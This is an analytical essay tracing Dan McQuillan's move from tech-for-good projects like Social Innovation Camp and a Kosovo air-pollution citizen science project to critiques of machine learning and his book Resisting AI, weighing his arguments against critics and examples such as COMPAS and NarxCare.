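# Dan McQuillan's shift from tech-for-good optimism to resisting AI

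## Digital campaigning at Amnesty and the Social Innovation Camps, to 2012

Dan McQuillan is an academic at Goldsmiths, University of London, who argues that people should resist artificial intelligence (AI) as companies and governments now build it. He trained as a physicist and worked until 2012 in tech for good, the use of digital tools, often built by volunteers or start-ups, to tackle social problems. Between 2014 and 2018 he turned to criticising data science and its main technique, machine learning, in which a computer fits a rule to past examples and applies it to new cases. From 2019 to 2023 he moved to outright opposition, rejected "AI for good" as well, and published the book *Resisting AI* (2022). Since 2024 he has worked on "decomputing", a programme for reducing dependence on large-scale computing. These phases overlap, and *Dan McQuillan*, a short biography from the Berlin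 arts festival transmediale, describes him as both the technical lead of a citizen science project in Kosovo and a researcher of "data luddism".

### Multikulti and Amnesty

After a PhD in experimental particle physics, McQuillan worked with people with learning disabilities and as a mental health advocate, according to Monoskop's wiki biography *Dan McQuillan*. Andrus and tang mention in *Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan* that he also took part in the 2001 protests against the G8 summit in Genoa.

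His first well-documented web project was Multikulti, a site offering translated advice and information to refugees, asylum seekers and others in Britain who read little English. The idea came from community groups in Haringey, north London. Multikulti's *About Us* explains that the groups wanted to keep their information up to date and stop agencies from duplicating each other's translations. McQuillan initiated the project, a charity called Lasa (the London Advice Service Alliance) managed it, and the Big Lottery Fund funded it. The site eventually covered 12 languages, and its new translations dealt with immigration, health, and discrimination and racism. The translators were bilingual advisers or community translators who knew what clients needed, and a user group told the project team what agencies and the public thought of the results.

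In an October 2004 update, Lasa (2004) reported a run of messages and phone calls asking for advice on asylum and other matters, and explained that the team could not respond because Multikulti only provided translated information. A Somali speaker could learn from the site how the asylum system worked, but still needed an adviser for help with arguing a case.

McQuillan then joined Amnesty International as global web manager, when "web 2.0", meaning sites whose users supply much of the content, was taking shape. He set up a new Directorate of E-communications, which Andrus and tang describe as Amnesty's first digital directorate. He also headed Amnesty's first delegation to the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on how the internet should be run, first held in Athens in autumn 2006. In its opening statement, Amnesty International (2006) called the internet "a powerful force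 for human rights" and warned that some governments were imprisoning people for using it. McQuillan seems to have shared the organisation's view that the technology was good and the danger came from states that interfered with it. About five years after the Athens meeting, when an interviewer asked him what an artists' membership body should be doing, he answered, "Defending a free internet!" He also served as a director of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights in Britain.

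After Amnesty, McQuillan had two more jobs as head of digital, at Make Your Mark, a campaign to promote entrepreneurship, and at Media for Development, where the aim was to involve marginalised communities in designing digital projects.

### How a Social Innovation Camp worked

In early 2008 McQuillan co-founded Social Innovation Camp with a small group that included Anna Maybank, Paul Miller and Christian Ahlert. The Young Foundation, a London centre for social innovation, and Nesta, which funds innovation in Britain, supported it. In their call for the first camp, which appeared in CUE's *A Social Innovation Camp* (2008), the organisers asked what would happen if social innovators and software developers had only 48 hours to solve a set of social problems. They believed that too many ideas "never meet the right people".

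The method had a fixed order, and the organisers wrote it up in a manual that they called the cookbook.

1. The organisers published a call for ideas. Belam (2011), in *Hackovation*, his notes on a talk that McQuillan gave in London that November, puts the usual response at more than 200.
2. They cut the list to about six. This gave a camp defined goals, where an ordinary hack day had a loose theme or none.
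3. They invited people individually, so that each camp had a balance of skills. Marketing people and even philosophers came along with the programmers and designers.
4. On the first evening the participants met, and teams formed around the ideas. From then on the idea belonged to the team, which could change it as it liked.
5. The teams had the weekend to turn the idea into a working prototype.
6. They presented the results to a panel, which gave small sums to the best.

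McQuillan thought the arrangement suited programmers in particular, because they had to explain their work to people outside their trade and weren't just handed a long specification to build.

The first camp took place on 4–6 April 2008 in Bethnal Green, east London. *Accelerating social innovation* (2008), written by a Nesta backer and published by 100%Open, reports that the camp drew 80 ideas, fewer than later calls did, and brought together 100 people for 44 hours to work on seven projects. Nobody arrived in a ready-made team, and on the first night people wore stickers with words such as "geek" or "troublemaker" to get them talking. The first prize of £2,000 went to Enabled by Design, which aimed to connect disabled people with product designers who could make better everyday aids. Rate Your Prison, a tool for the families of prisoners, won £1,000 as runner-up. Other teams built a site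 for lending rarely used items within trusted groups and one to help jobseekers with their CVs.

Most of the projects had a prototype website by the end, according to a participant's account in Crisscrossed's *Collaboration for change* (2008). This is good evidence that the format could produce software quickly, but little evidence of whether the software eased anyone's problem. The people writing these accounts were also enthusiasts who had just had an exhilarating weekend.

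The Wibi.it team had built a tool that let shoppers scan a barcode with a phone and read what other people knew about the product. In New Statesman's *Social Innovation Camp* (2008), a team member noted that for one shopper an "informed choice" meant tracing bananas back to the farm, while for another it meant finding a lower price, and asked which should take precedence in the design. In a 48-hour project, whoever was in the room would have to decide.

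### Why McQuillan preferred camps to charities

McQuillan's simplest argument was about speed. In the 2011 talk, he said that rapid prototyping got projects running much faster than non-governmental organisations (NGOs) ever managed. He also argued in a Guardian article, summarised in Goldsmiths' *Dan McQuillan*, that people could now prototype a solution in less time than it took to fill in a funding application.

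He also had a political reason, which he stated most bluntly in September 2009, when a camp ran alongside a conference of Central and East European civil society groups in Bratislava. Frontline Club's *The spirit of Punk lives on in Social Innovation Camps* quotes his blog from that week. Twenty years after the fall of the Berlin Wall, he wrote, NGOs had become top-down and dependent on donors and governments, and they feared that active citizens would break their "monopoly on problems". In his experience, people who worked for an NGO filtered out ideas that would not fit its expectations, even good new ones. An organisation that brought an idea to a camp would want to control it, and that would "kill the magic". He wanted the camps to help individuals use the web to change things themselves, rather than make charities more efficient. For him, the "liberatory potential of digital" was that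 people could do this without asking for permission. He compared the camps to punk and named the Dead Kennedys as their godfathers.

This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the main obstacles to solving social problems are organisational, such as gatekeepers and overheads, so cheap tools for working together remove most of them. The second is that people who experience a problem, or are angry about it, know well enough what to build. McQuillan held the second quite firmly. He said in 2011 that the camp ideas that worked best had started from frustration, for instance with badly made living aids or with having no way to give the police or the health service feedback.

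Even the evidence from Bratislava makes the first assumption look weaker. One team there used Ushahidi, an open-source mapping tool first used in Kenya to document post-election violence, to build a site that mapped extremist attacks on Roma in the Czech Republic. The team built the prototype in a weekend, but keeping such a map accurate and getting anyone to act on it takes years and paid staff. McQuillan conceded as much when he told the Frontline Club that civil society now had to work out how to support the projects. The event also depended on institutions. The organisation behind the conference had wanted something innovative to attract younger people, and McQuillan suspected that the NGOs regarded the camp as "a kind of cabaret".

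Local organisers nevertheless took up the format widely. By the end of 2011 there had been camps in Georgia, Azerbaijan, Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Australia, South Korea and Nigeria, among other countries. McQuillan found that teams in Bratislava and Kyrgyzstan picked many of the same problems as teams in Britain, but had to do much more of the data and infrastructure work themselves because the state's IT was less developed.

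### What became of the projects

The camps' main success is GoodGym, which organises runners to visit isolated older people and do physical jobs for community groups. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, its founder, Ivo Gormley, spent a couple of years thinking about the idea and testing it before he entered it for Social Innovation Camp in 2008. It won the second London camp that December, where about 60 people worked on seven ideas, according to Matthews (2008) in *Social Innovation Camp*. ConnectSport's *'Real connection and community are worth fighting for'* dates Gormley's first run to see an older neighbour to 2007, while GoodGym's *Ivo's leaving party* (2026) dates it to 2009. The earlier date fits better with his having tested the idea before the camp.

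GoodGym grew slowly at first. ConnectSport's *GoodGym opens in 50th location* describes a single group in Tower Hamlets that spread to three more London boroughs in 2012 and hired its first professional running coach. Gormley was working on it full-time by 2013, and from then on GoodGym added about ten locations a year. Age UK and the Red Cross helped find older people who wanted a visitor, and New Balance and BT provided sponsorship in addition to the runners' donations. By 2025, GoodGym was active in 65 areas of England and Wales, and Gormley had received an OBE. When he stepped down as chief executive in 2026, GoodGym reported totals of more than 27,000 people and 425,000 good deeds.

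McQuillan could fairly claim GoodGym as a vindication of the camps, though it supports his case against charities less well. The idea predated the camp weekend, the expansion began more than three years after it, and two of the country's largest charities supplied the introductions. Isolated people are helped by a visit from a runner, which no website can replace. GoodGym's history fits better with the advice of his fellow organiser Paul Miller, who took a start-up routine from the camps: find a need and a customer, build something simple, measure its effect, learn and repeat, and grow only once it works. Miller went on to Bethnal Green Ventures, which continued in that direction, and the same method could lead to investors and customers as easily as to punk.

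Enabled by Design and MyPolice are less well documented. MyPolice, a site for open conversations between the public and the police, won the third camp, in Glasgow in June 2009, and McQuillan still counted it among his favourites in early 2012. Goldsmiths listed both projects beside GoodGym as successes of the camps, but neither became a national organisation as GoodGym did.

### Occupy, Tahrir Square and open source

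By November 2011 McQuillan was teaching at Goldsmiths and applying the camps' vocabulary to politics more broadly. That month he gave a talk to Hacks/Hackers London, a meet-up for journalists and programmers. The Occupy movement had set up protest camps against economic inequality that autumn, and McQuillan suggested that the protesters were doing a kind of prototyping, because they were living the way they wanted others to live. He also showed a picture of Tahrir Square in Cairo, the centre of Egypt's uprising earlier that year. The crowd there had organised itself into areas for different needs, and he compared this to open-source culture, in which programmers who share an interest build software together without a central manager.

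The principle McQuillan saw in Occupy, that a movement should already work the way it wants society to work, has an older name, prefigurative politics. In 2011 he explained it in the language of software development. Andrus and tang found the same principle in his 2022 book, where he applied it to resisting AI.

Martin Belam, who wrote up the talk on his blog, was not convinced, because people had organised protests long before Linux. The Jarrow marchers of 1936, who walked to London to protest against unemployment, found beds each night through local supporters, and the rebels of 1381 knew that marching into the capital would get them noticed. Belam thought open source and online dissent were copying forms of organisation that people had used for centuries. He accepted that technology enables protest, citing Facebook and text messages in Egypt, but doubted that it determines anything.

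This is hard to dispute as history. It does not quite refute McQuillan, who by Belam's own account made a comparison and did not claim that software had taught the Egyptians to organise. But it does challenge his 2009 claim that the camps' leverage was digital. If people could always organise themselves without permission, he needed to say what the digital part added. His best answer in the talk was the volunteer "crisis camps" for Haiti, where people with technical skills could help from a distance, when earlier they would have been powerless.

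McQuillan had reservations of his own by this time. The talk came with a warning against mistaking clicktivism, the signing and sharing of things online, for activism. In an interview of about January 2012 with the artists' organisation a-n, he attributed successful online campaigning to serendipity, which he said made it hard for traditional organisations and favoured "agile movements". He said this despite having built a digital directorate at Amnesty, one of the world's largest human rights organisations. He was still hopeful about the camps, and said that web technologies let people "hack concepts and problems at the same time".

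McQuillan's most serious doubt was about participation. The interviewer credited him with having used participatory digital innovation to empower marginalised communities, and asked how it had worked. He replied that participatory development and digital innovation had "yet to consummate their union", apart from two kinds of exception. He attributed the first kind to luck, and gave the example of Savvy Chavvy, a social network for young Gypsies and Travellers. He attributed the second to the spirit of Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who held that poor people should learn by analysing their own situation and acting to change it. His example was Apps for Good, a scheme that taught young people to make apps for problems they had chosen.

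## Growing doubts about data science, 2014 to 2018

### Measuring the air in Kosovo

McQuillan soon tried out Freire's approach himself. In June 2014 he helped start Science for Change Kosovo at a planning weekend in UNICEF's Innovations Lab in Prishtina, the capital, with partners he knew from the Social Innovation Camps there. The project was a form of citizen science, in which people who aren't professional scientists take part in research, often just by collecting data for an experiment that a scientist has designed. In *Science for Change Kosovo (SfCK)*, an essay from around the end of 2015, McQuillan called the project "radical" because he wanted local people to take part in every stage, from framing the questions to interpreting the results.

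In *Science for Change*, the Czech foreign ministry, which helped pay for the work, lists the three sites as Prishtina, Drenas and Plemetina. Drenas has a ferronickel plant, and Plemetina lies beside power stations that burn lignite, a dirty kind of coal.

The young people began with two instruments, the Smart Citizen Kit and the diffusion tube. The kit, a box of sensors with an open design, sent a reading to the internet every second. The tube has no electronics. It hangs outdoors for about a month, and a laboratory then works out the average level of nitrogen dioxide, a harmful gas from traffic and power stations. Nobody had calibrated the kits, so the team put kits and tubes side by side to compare their readings. The comparison failed because the kits' readings spiked so severely. This ended the hope of a live pollution map and of automatic tweets to members of parliament whenever pollution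 exceeded European limits.

The tubes revealed hotspots in Prishtina that the government's data had missed. Making Sense, a European research project that the group joined, published the figures in *Pollution hotspots in Prishtina* (2017). In December 2015, parts of the city centre had more than 65 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic metre. The limit is 40, but it applies to the yearly average, so one bad winter month does not prove a breach. However, readings still ranged from 45 to 65 in September 2016, during one of the cleaner times of year, so a breach at the worst spots is likely. The group also began measuring fine dust with portable detectors.

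The political effects are harder to judge. Data from Drenas went into reports to a parliamentary commission, and the environment ministry took the ferronickel plant to court, but McQuillan noted that both had become caught up in party political battles. A smaller success in 2017 is easier to credit to the campaign. Kosovo's environmental protection agency had published no air data that year when activists complained on Facebook. Four days later it put four months of data online, according to Making Sense's *Small victory, campaign street action, air pollution measurements and more…* (2017). The activists also invited every political party to a debate on air pollution before the June election, but none accepted.

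The University of Dundee's *Design for Environmental Monitoring* (2022) credits the campaign with much more, including an emergency ban on city-centre traffic and a 2018 constitutional amendment recognising a right to clean air. The amendment is doubtful, because Periskopi's *Thermocentrals won't change filters this year* describes a 19-point resolution in which the Assembly only threatened to start changing the constitution if the government did not act.

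McQuillan was already wary of this kind of claim. In his essay he wrote that there was "not an obvious link between data and agency", and he did not think participation was the same as empowerment. He worried that "smart city" schemes could oblige people to measure their surroundings while making society less democratic. In 2009 he had expected digital tools to let people change things without asking permission, but people in Kosovo who had the tools and the measurements still needed someone in power to respond.

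### Should citizen science oppose science?

In *The Countercultural Potential of Citizen Science*, McQuillan (2014) complained that most citizen science projects aimed to be respectable. He preferred the example of Science for the People, which, unlike citizen science, openly criticized power. Young American physicists started the movement in opposition to the Vietnam War. It gave technical help to the Black Panthers' street clinics and published a magazine until 1989.

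He then criticised the authority of science itself. Scientists publicly present their work as a reliable machine for producing truths, he wrote, but he knew from his training in particle physics that their private opinions were far more mixed. He cited an attempt to repeat landmark cancer studies that reproduced only 11 per cent of the findings, though he allowed that this might be an extreme case. His alternative was "nomadic science", a term from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. It means empirical work that stays with a local problem, counts people's experience as evidence and makes no claim to universal truth. Deleuze and Guattari called established science "Royal science". McQuillan thought the Kosovo project was testing the change from Royal to nomadic science, because it used Freire's teaching as the starting point for its measurements.

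Kullenberg (2015), in *Citizen Science as Resistance*, replied that citizen science succeeds by using Royal science. After a chemical release from a Californian refinery in 1994, residents collected air samples in buckets that cost $125 each and imitated a $2,000 scientific canister. The buckets helped 6,000 people win an $80 million settlement. The residents were fighting an oil company and needed measurements that a laboratory and a court would accept.

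The work in Kosovo supports Kullenberg on this point. McQuillan's team worried about calibration as any physicist would, and the readings that were taken seriously came from tubes whose results a London laboratory had certified. McQuillan is more persuasive about who decides what to measure, and Kullenberg agreed with him about that.

### How supervised machine learning works

McQuillan's other subject in these years was how companies and governments used data. The people described by the data usually had no part in choosing the questions it was used to answer. He thought critics needed to know what the algorithms do. *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism* (2017) explains supervised machine learning with the example of tumours.

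A hospital has records of tumours that doctors have already diagnosed. Each record contains input features, such as the patient's age and the tumour's length, and a known outcome, the target, which is either malignant or benign. The algorithm multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score z, and turns the score into a probability p with the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

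A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of 4 gives 0.98. The first weights are little more than guesses, so many predictions are wrong. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the known diagnoses, and the algorithm changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Training ends when the loss stops falling. The hospital can then enter a new patient's features and get a prediction.

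This procedure requires no knowledge of what causes tumours. It finds the weights that best fit past cases, and would do the same for house prices or terrorism suspects. McQuillan also pointed out that somebody chose the sigmoid function because it works well, and he objected that it pushes almost every case towards 0 or 1 and removes the ambiguous middle. He overstated this, because if age and length are poor guides to malignancy, training produces small weights and many uncertain predictions. The sharp division comes from whoever chooses the probability at which to act.

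His objection to neural networks is stronger. These have one or more hidden layers between the features and the target, where the network forms its own features during training. Its operators can read every number in a hidden layer and still may be unable to say what the numbers represent. McQuillan called this "insight through opacity", meaning that the prediction may be useful but nobody can follow the reasoning behind it. Commercial secrecy makes the problem worse, but publishing the code would not remove it.

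### Predictions with the force of law

McQuillan (2015), in *Algorithmic States of Exception*, argued that predictions were beginning to work like law without being subject to the law's safeguards. He started with databases. Older relational databases keep information in fixed tables, so their designers must decide in advance what they will want to ask. Newer "NoSQL" databases don't need fixed tables, so organisations can collect data before they have questions, then search it for patterns and predict what people will do.

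McQuillan next argues that institutions act on a prediction before the person has done anything. Chicago police had a "heat list" of 420 people whom an algorithm had picked out as likely to be involved in a shooting, and a commander visited them with a warning. One man feared that his neighbours would take him for an informer. When critics accused the police of discriminating against black residents, officials answered that the analysis was mathematical.

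McQuillan interpreted such cases using the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's idea of a "state of exception". In a state of exception, such as martial law, a government suspends the law but its actions keep the force of law. McQuillan thought algorithms were creating partial versions of this in everyday life. A person could lose a loan, a flight or a Facebook account without a proper explanation or anyone to appeal to.

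He concluded that privacy law might be useful as a tactic but was futile as a strategy. Due process requires open reasoning, but a predictive algorithm's reasoning is hidden. Data protection also depends on a boundary between public and private, and these systems operate regardless of it.

The Chicago list fits this argument well, but some of McQuillan's other examples don't. He included the US no-fly list without describing any algorithm that put people on it, and he cited a report from a court trial about it, so the law still applied to the list to some extent. He also moved quickly from claiming that existing law does not cover such cases to claiming that law cannot cover them, and his examples support only the first claim.

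He looked for resistance outside the law. He compared the hackers of Anonymous to medieval heretics who recognised no earthly authority. He compared CryptoParties, where people teach each other to encrypt their messages, to the food rioters of the 18th century, who seized grain, sold it at a price they thought fair and often gave the owners the money. Encryption would likewise set a price on surveillance, which one activist hoped to raise from 13 cents per person per day to $10,000. The plan did not include improving machine learning, so in that respect the 2015 paper is closer to McQuillan's later opposition than the papers that came next are.

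### Paranoia and convivial tools

In 2016 McQuillan's assessment of data science became more pessimistic, but he also began to look for a good use for it. His paper *Algorithmic paranoia and the convivial alternative* drew on the political scientist James C. Scott, who had studied why grand state projects such as forced villagisation in Tanzania ended in disaster. Scott found four conditions behind these disasters: a bureaucratic ordering of society, an overconfident faith in rational design, an authoritarian state, and a civil society too weak to resist. McQuillan argued that government by algorithm met all four.

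The first two conditions fit. He argued that algorithms meet the third, authoritarianism, because they escape democratic oversight, but this is much milder than the coercion behind Scott's cases. The fourth is hard to reconcile with his own account of CryptoParties and Anonymous a year earlier.

He then added a fifth condition, paranoia. A paranoid person finds meaning in coincidence, and machine learning looks for patterns whether or not there is a cause behind them. Its predictions can also be self-confirming, because an institution that acts on a prediction changes how people behave and how officials treat them, and this affects the data for the next round of training.

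His most alarming example was SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme described in documents leaked by Edward Snowden. It searched the phone records of 55 million people for terrorist couriers. The analysts had data on seven known couriers, and used six to train the algorithm and one to test it. With a population that large, even a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would pick out 5,500 innocent people. McQuillan acknowledged that the leaked slides did not show how directly the results influenced drone strikes, but the case is still good evidence of bad statistics being used where mistakes could kill people.

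McQuillan's remedy combined two ideas. The first, from the feminist theorist of science Donna Haraway, was that every observer sees from a particular position and should answer for it. The second was conviviality, from Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society. Illich called a tool convivial if people could control it and it widened their independence, and he counted institutions such as schools as tools, along with machines. He thought that tools make people dependent once they grow beyond a certain size, so a society has to set limits on them. He proposed "counterfoil research" to detect when a tool was starting to do harm and to help the first people it would hurt recognise their common position.

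McQuillan thought machine learning could become convivial if it helped people to learn and to trust their own ability to solve problems. But he gave no example of a convivial algorithm, and even wondered whether the blockchain might serve this purpose instead. He also didn't propose a particular limit, although limits were central to Illich's idea of conviviality. He wanted more than the correction of errors because he thought the commitment to prediction was too strong for evidence of false positives to overcome.

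### Machine learning for the people

In the 2017 paper, McQuillan tried to explain that commitment. He traced it to Neoplatonism, a philosophical tradition in which a perfect mathematical order lies behind the imperfect world of the senses. He pointed out that Copernicus preferred his Sun-centred system for its symmetry, even though its simple early version gave less accurate predictions than the old system. McQuillan believed that data science had a similar appeal. Its practitioners don't claim to have found a deeper reality, but institutions treat their results as if they had, and give a score more weight than the account of the person it describes.

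McQuillan called data science "machinic" because, unlike a philosophy, it acts on its conclusions. A social worker who receives a score for the risk of child abuse has to respond quickly and can't check the reasoning. McQuillan feared that this would produce what Hannah Arendt, writing about the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, called thoughtlessness, in which people carry out a procedure and no longer judge what they are doing.

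This also explains his impatience with the reforms being proposed at the time. In his view, opening up company algorithms would not make a neural network intelligible, and audits could examine only systems with a public interface. He thought computer scientists who tried to remove discrimination from the data were doing something worthwhile, but they treated data science as a set of methods and ignored the institutions around it.

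McQuillan wanted a different way of doing data science, and he began with standpoint theory. The philosopher Sandra Harding argued that scientific method is good at exposing one person's bias but poor at exposing assumptions that everyone in a field shares. In her view, people who are badly served by existing institutions are more likely to notice these assumptions, so research that starts from their lives can be more objective. McQuillan gave the example of a biologist who used Harding's ideas to question plans for high doses of the hormone melatonin as a contraceptive. She kept the same laboratory methods but turned to studying melatonin's other effects on the brain. A similar machine learning project would let the people affected choose the question and help decide what the answer meant.

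The second idea, Karen Barad's agential realism, comes from quantum physics. Niels Bohr held that the properties physicists measure are not fully defined apart from the arrangement that measures them. Barad extended this to society and argued that instruments, categories and institutions help make the things they describe. McQuillan gave an example in his 2015 paper. The British government used data to identify "troubled families" and gave each one a keyworker, whose task was to get the parents into work and the children back to school. What happened next became new data about the family, so the label changed the lives of the families it described. McQuillan reasoned that if data science helps make reality in this way, people can take part in making it differently. The example is convincing without the quantum physics, which serves more as an analogy than as a reason.

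McQuillan still had hopes for machine learning at this point. He thought it could add a lot of value in a carefully designed tool for clinical decisions, and he did not want to "throw the baby out with the bathwater". He called "machine learning for the people" a real possibility. His model for this was Graph Commons, a Turkish platform that lets people without mathematical training map networks. Its users had charted the political and commercial connections behind the destruction of Gezi Park in Istanbul.

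Graph Commons is a good example of a community using an abstract method for its own purposes, but it isn't machine learning, and McQuillan presented it only as a parallel. The difference matters for his argument because people can look at a network map and challenge each link, which he had said they could not do with a neural network.

### People's councils

In 2018 McQuillan proposed a way to put affected people in charge. He still did not think that machine learning was inherently bad or dangerous, and he wanted to make its use ethical. He did not describe any single event that had turned him against data science, either in this proposal or in the earlier papers. His emphasis had shifted since 2017 from a new kind of data science to a democratic check on the existing kind.

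His best argument for the councils came from COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The company behind it said the scores were fair because defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Of those who scored 7, 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of black defendants went on to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 42 per cent of black people as medium or high risk, but only 22 per cent of white people. When the two groups have different re-arrest rates, no useful algorithm can be fair in both ways, so somebody has to choose between them on grounds other than mathematics.

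A parliament or a court could also make that choice, but McQuillan preferred people's councils, self-organised assemblies of those affected, because he thought an ethical decision required detailed knowledge of people's circumstances. The councils would meet face to face wherever automated decisions had severe effects, and everyone would have an equal say. Councils with the same concern, such as borders or social care, would form regional councils by sending deputies they could recall at any time. In Australia's "robodebt" scheme, an algorithm raised welfare debts against thousands of people, often wrongly, and each of them had to disprove the debt alone. A council could have let them compare cases and challenge the system together.

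McQuillan offered two modern precedents. Patients' councils in mental health services had gotten patients' own accounts heard alongside those of psychiatrists. In 1976, a committee of shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace drew up a plan to make heat pumps, wind turbines and other useful products instead of weapons. Management rejected the plan, but many of its ideas later became mainstream.

The Lucas case shows the main gap in the proposal. McQuillan gave the councils no legal powers, no right to see a system's data and no way to force an agency to switch the system off. They were to rely on collective refusal. The Lucas workers had skills that their employer needed, but people on welfare have much less to withhold, and McQuillan did not explain how they could refuse a decision by the agency that pays their benefits.

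## The case for resisting AI instead of reforming it, 2019 to 2023

In April 2019 McQuillan returned to the people's councils, which he now wanted to be part of an "antifascist AI". He described this in *Towards an anti-fascist AI* (2019), a talk at Goldsmiths that became an openDemocracy article of the same name. He expanded the argument in a book chapter, *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid* (2021), and then in *Resisting AI* (2022), which has four chapters on what is wrong with AI and three on what people could do about it. His analysis stayed much the same over these years, but he went from asking for a different kind of AI in 2019 to calling himself an abolitionist by 2023.

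### Sorting people by correlation

In the 2021 chapter, McQuillan contrasted machine learning with conventional statistics. Statisticians try to work out how variables are related and how large their errors might be, while people who build machine learning systems need only good predictions. He argued that when the data describe people, the prediction is about others with similar records rather than the person concerned.

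In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (2022), an essay adapted from the book, he gave the American example of NarxCare, a system that searches medical and other records and scores each patient's risk of an overdose. Many states require doctors and pharmacists to use databases of this kind. Vets sometimes prescribe opioids for sick dogs in the owner's name, and NarxCare has counted these prescriptions against the owner. Hospitals and doctors have then refused painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis. The system has also used a history of sexual abuse as a predictor of addiction.

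A programmer could correct the error with the dog prescriptions. The abuse history supports McQuillan's case better. The correlation may well be real, but acting on it still means withholding medicine from someone because of what another person did to them.

McQuillan didn't object to all sorting, and saw little harm in ranking the likely faults of an engineering system. Toni Selkälä (2022), reviewing the book in *Healthily futile*, complained of "nightmarish visions of Big Brother" and thought a critique should not rest on a caricature of AI. This criticism is partly fair, because a hospital can also use correlations to decide who needs a scan soonest, but in nearly all of McQuillan's examples an institution uses a prediction to withhold something or punish someone.

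### Rationing

His explanation was that the institutions were short of money. After the 2008 financial crisis, British governments cut public services while poverty and demand for help were rising, and officials could rank people to decide who got what was left. McQuillan called this "AI under austerity" in 2019. He later told Computer Weekly, in *AI interview*, that AI finds "statistically refined ways to divide an ever smaller pie". He also thought AI made rationing look like a technical matter, so officials could change who received help without a political debate.

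McQuillan doubted that having a human check the computer's decisions would prevent the worst results, because that person works for the same institution and is under the same pressure to save money.

Ministers decided on the cuts, and a council could use a similar model to find people who are entitled to a benefit but haven't claimed it. Stürmer and Carrigan (2023), in their review *Resisting AI*, regretted that McQuillan did not explore uses such as fairer allocation of resources. He could reply that institutions buy these systems mainly to save money, but he supported this with individual cases, most of which he chose because they had gone badly. These cases are good evidence that AI can serve austerity, but they don't show how often it does.

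### Hidden causes and fixed groups

McQuillan also objected that prediction draws attention away from the causes people share. Suppose every family on a social worker's list is poor. Poverty can't help a model tell these families apart, so the model gives it no weight and relies on their differences. The social worker learns which parents look risky, but the analysis leaves out their poverty.

In 2021 McQuillan suggested that governments could reduce poverty and offer better drug treatment instead of paying for models that predict which parents will harm their children, since poverty and drug abuse are highly correlated with child abuse. He was relying on a correlation himself, although poverty and addiction plausibly do contribute to abuse. Even then, a social worker with too many referrals to handle would still have to decide whom to visit first.

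He also gave a new example of a label changing someone's life. On ResearchPod's *Developing AI for an anti-fascist future*, a podcast from his publisher recorded in summer 2022, he described the AI cameras in Amazon's American delivery vans. According to the drivers, the system can record them as driving unsafely when another car pulls in just ahead of them. The system is connected to the bonus scheme, so they lose money, and they find it hard to appeal. A driver may know that the camera is wrong, but the company treats them as a bad driver anyway.

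McQuillan went much further in the 2021 chapter and called AI "a racist technology", arguing that it segregates people and that racism is itself a technology of segregation. This argument depends on an unusually broad definition of racism. He makes a stronger, narrower point about facial recognition, which is that software that assigns people a race from their faces treats race as a physical fact and overrides what they say about themselves.

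### Why "anti-fascist"?

McQuillan thought that all this suited authoritarian politics. Right-wing populists blame social problems on particular groups and propose to exclude them. A system that attributes risk to people's own characteristics makes this approach look scientific, and also makes it easier to administer.

He also pointed out that IBM and its German subsidiary supplied the Nazis with punch card machines, and that the eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression, which are central to machine learning. The IBM case is relevant because a large company was willing to sell data processing to a fascist state. The origins of regression are much weaker evidence, since epidemiologists use the same mathematics to study how poverty makes people ill. McQuillan himself cited an estimate that austerity was linked to 120,000 excess deaths in Britain.

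He did not say that AI itself is fascist. In *Why We Must Resist AI*, a March 2023 episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, he explained that fascism is a political category and something people do together, and he accepted that reactionary politics would be on the rise without AI. Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024) noted the same qualification in McQuillan's book in his review, *Resisting AI*. In the book, McQuillan used the historian Roger Griffin's definition of fascism as "palingenetic ultranationalism", an extreme nationalism that promises the nation's rebirth, and wrote only that AI "lends itself to 'fascization'".

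Stürmer and Carrigan still found the link tenuous. They thought McQuillan rarely went beyond a critique of bureaucracy familiar from the twentieth century, and so missed what was specific to AI. They were more interested in his passing remark that fascists will claim to solve the social contradictions that AI makes worse. On this account, AI helps fascists indirectly, by making society more unequal, and its mathematics need not resemble their thinking. Andrus and tang were more convinced by the idea of "resonances", McQuillan's word for the fit between what a technology does easily and what a political movement wants. They thought it explained why the technical features of AI matter as well as the politics of its developers.

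A case from the 2022 podcast supports a modest version of the claim. The American retailer Target had learned to infer from purchases such as lotion and cotton buds that a customer was pregnant. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion, and the same kind of inference could now help police investigate a woman whose pregnancy had ended, although nobody had designed it for that. The danger came more from the court's decision than from the resonance between the technology and the far right.

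### What reform would leave in place

In 2019 McQuillan listed four remedies that he thought inadequate: removing bias from data, recruiting a wider range of engineers, writing ethical guidelines (which he regarded mostly as public relations), and making laws about fairness. He saw the "underlying problem" as an institution optimising for a single idea of what was best and then ranking people as deserving or undeserving. The usual complaint about algorithms, he wrote, is instead that they accuse the wrong people.

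To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that 10,000 people claim a benefit and 100 of them are committing fraud. A model flags 90 of the fraudsters and 10 per cent of the 9,900 honest claimants, or 990 people, so 92 per cent of the 1,080 people flagged are innocent. Reformers then improve the model so that it still catches 90 fraudsters but wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest claimants, or 99 people. The total number flagged falls to 189.

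The reform spares 891 people an investigation, and perhaps a stopped payment. More than half of those flagged are still innocent, but an agency that chose people at random would have to investigate about 9,000 to find as many fraudsters. McQuillan would still object that the agency treats every claimant as a suspect and that the 99 innocent people still flagged may never learn why the model picked them. He would also ask why the agency was spending money on finding fraud when the benefit might be too small to live on. Improving the model's accuracy can't resolve that question, but it still matters to the 891 people who avoid an investigation.

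To justify rejecting reform, rather than just calling it insufficient, McQuillan needed to show that it does harm, for instance by making a bad system respectable and harder to remove. He came close to this in March 2023, when he said that people who admit AI's problems and promise to manage them responsibly are more dangerous than its boosters, whom the public finds easier to dismiss. This may be true, but he offered little evidence that improved systems last longer than crude ones.

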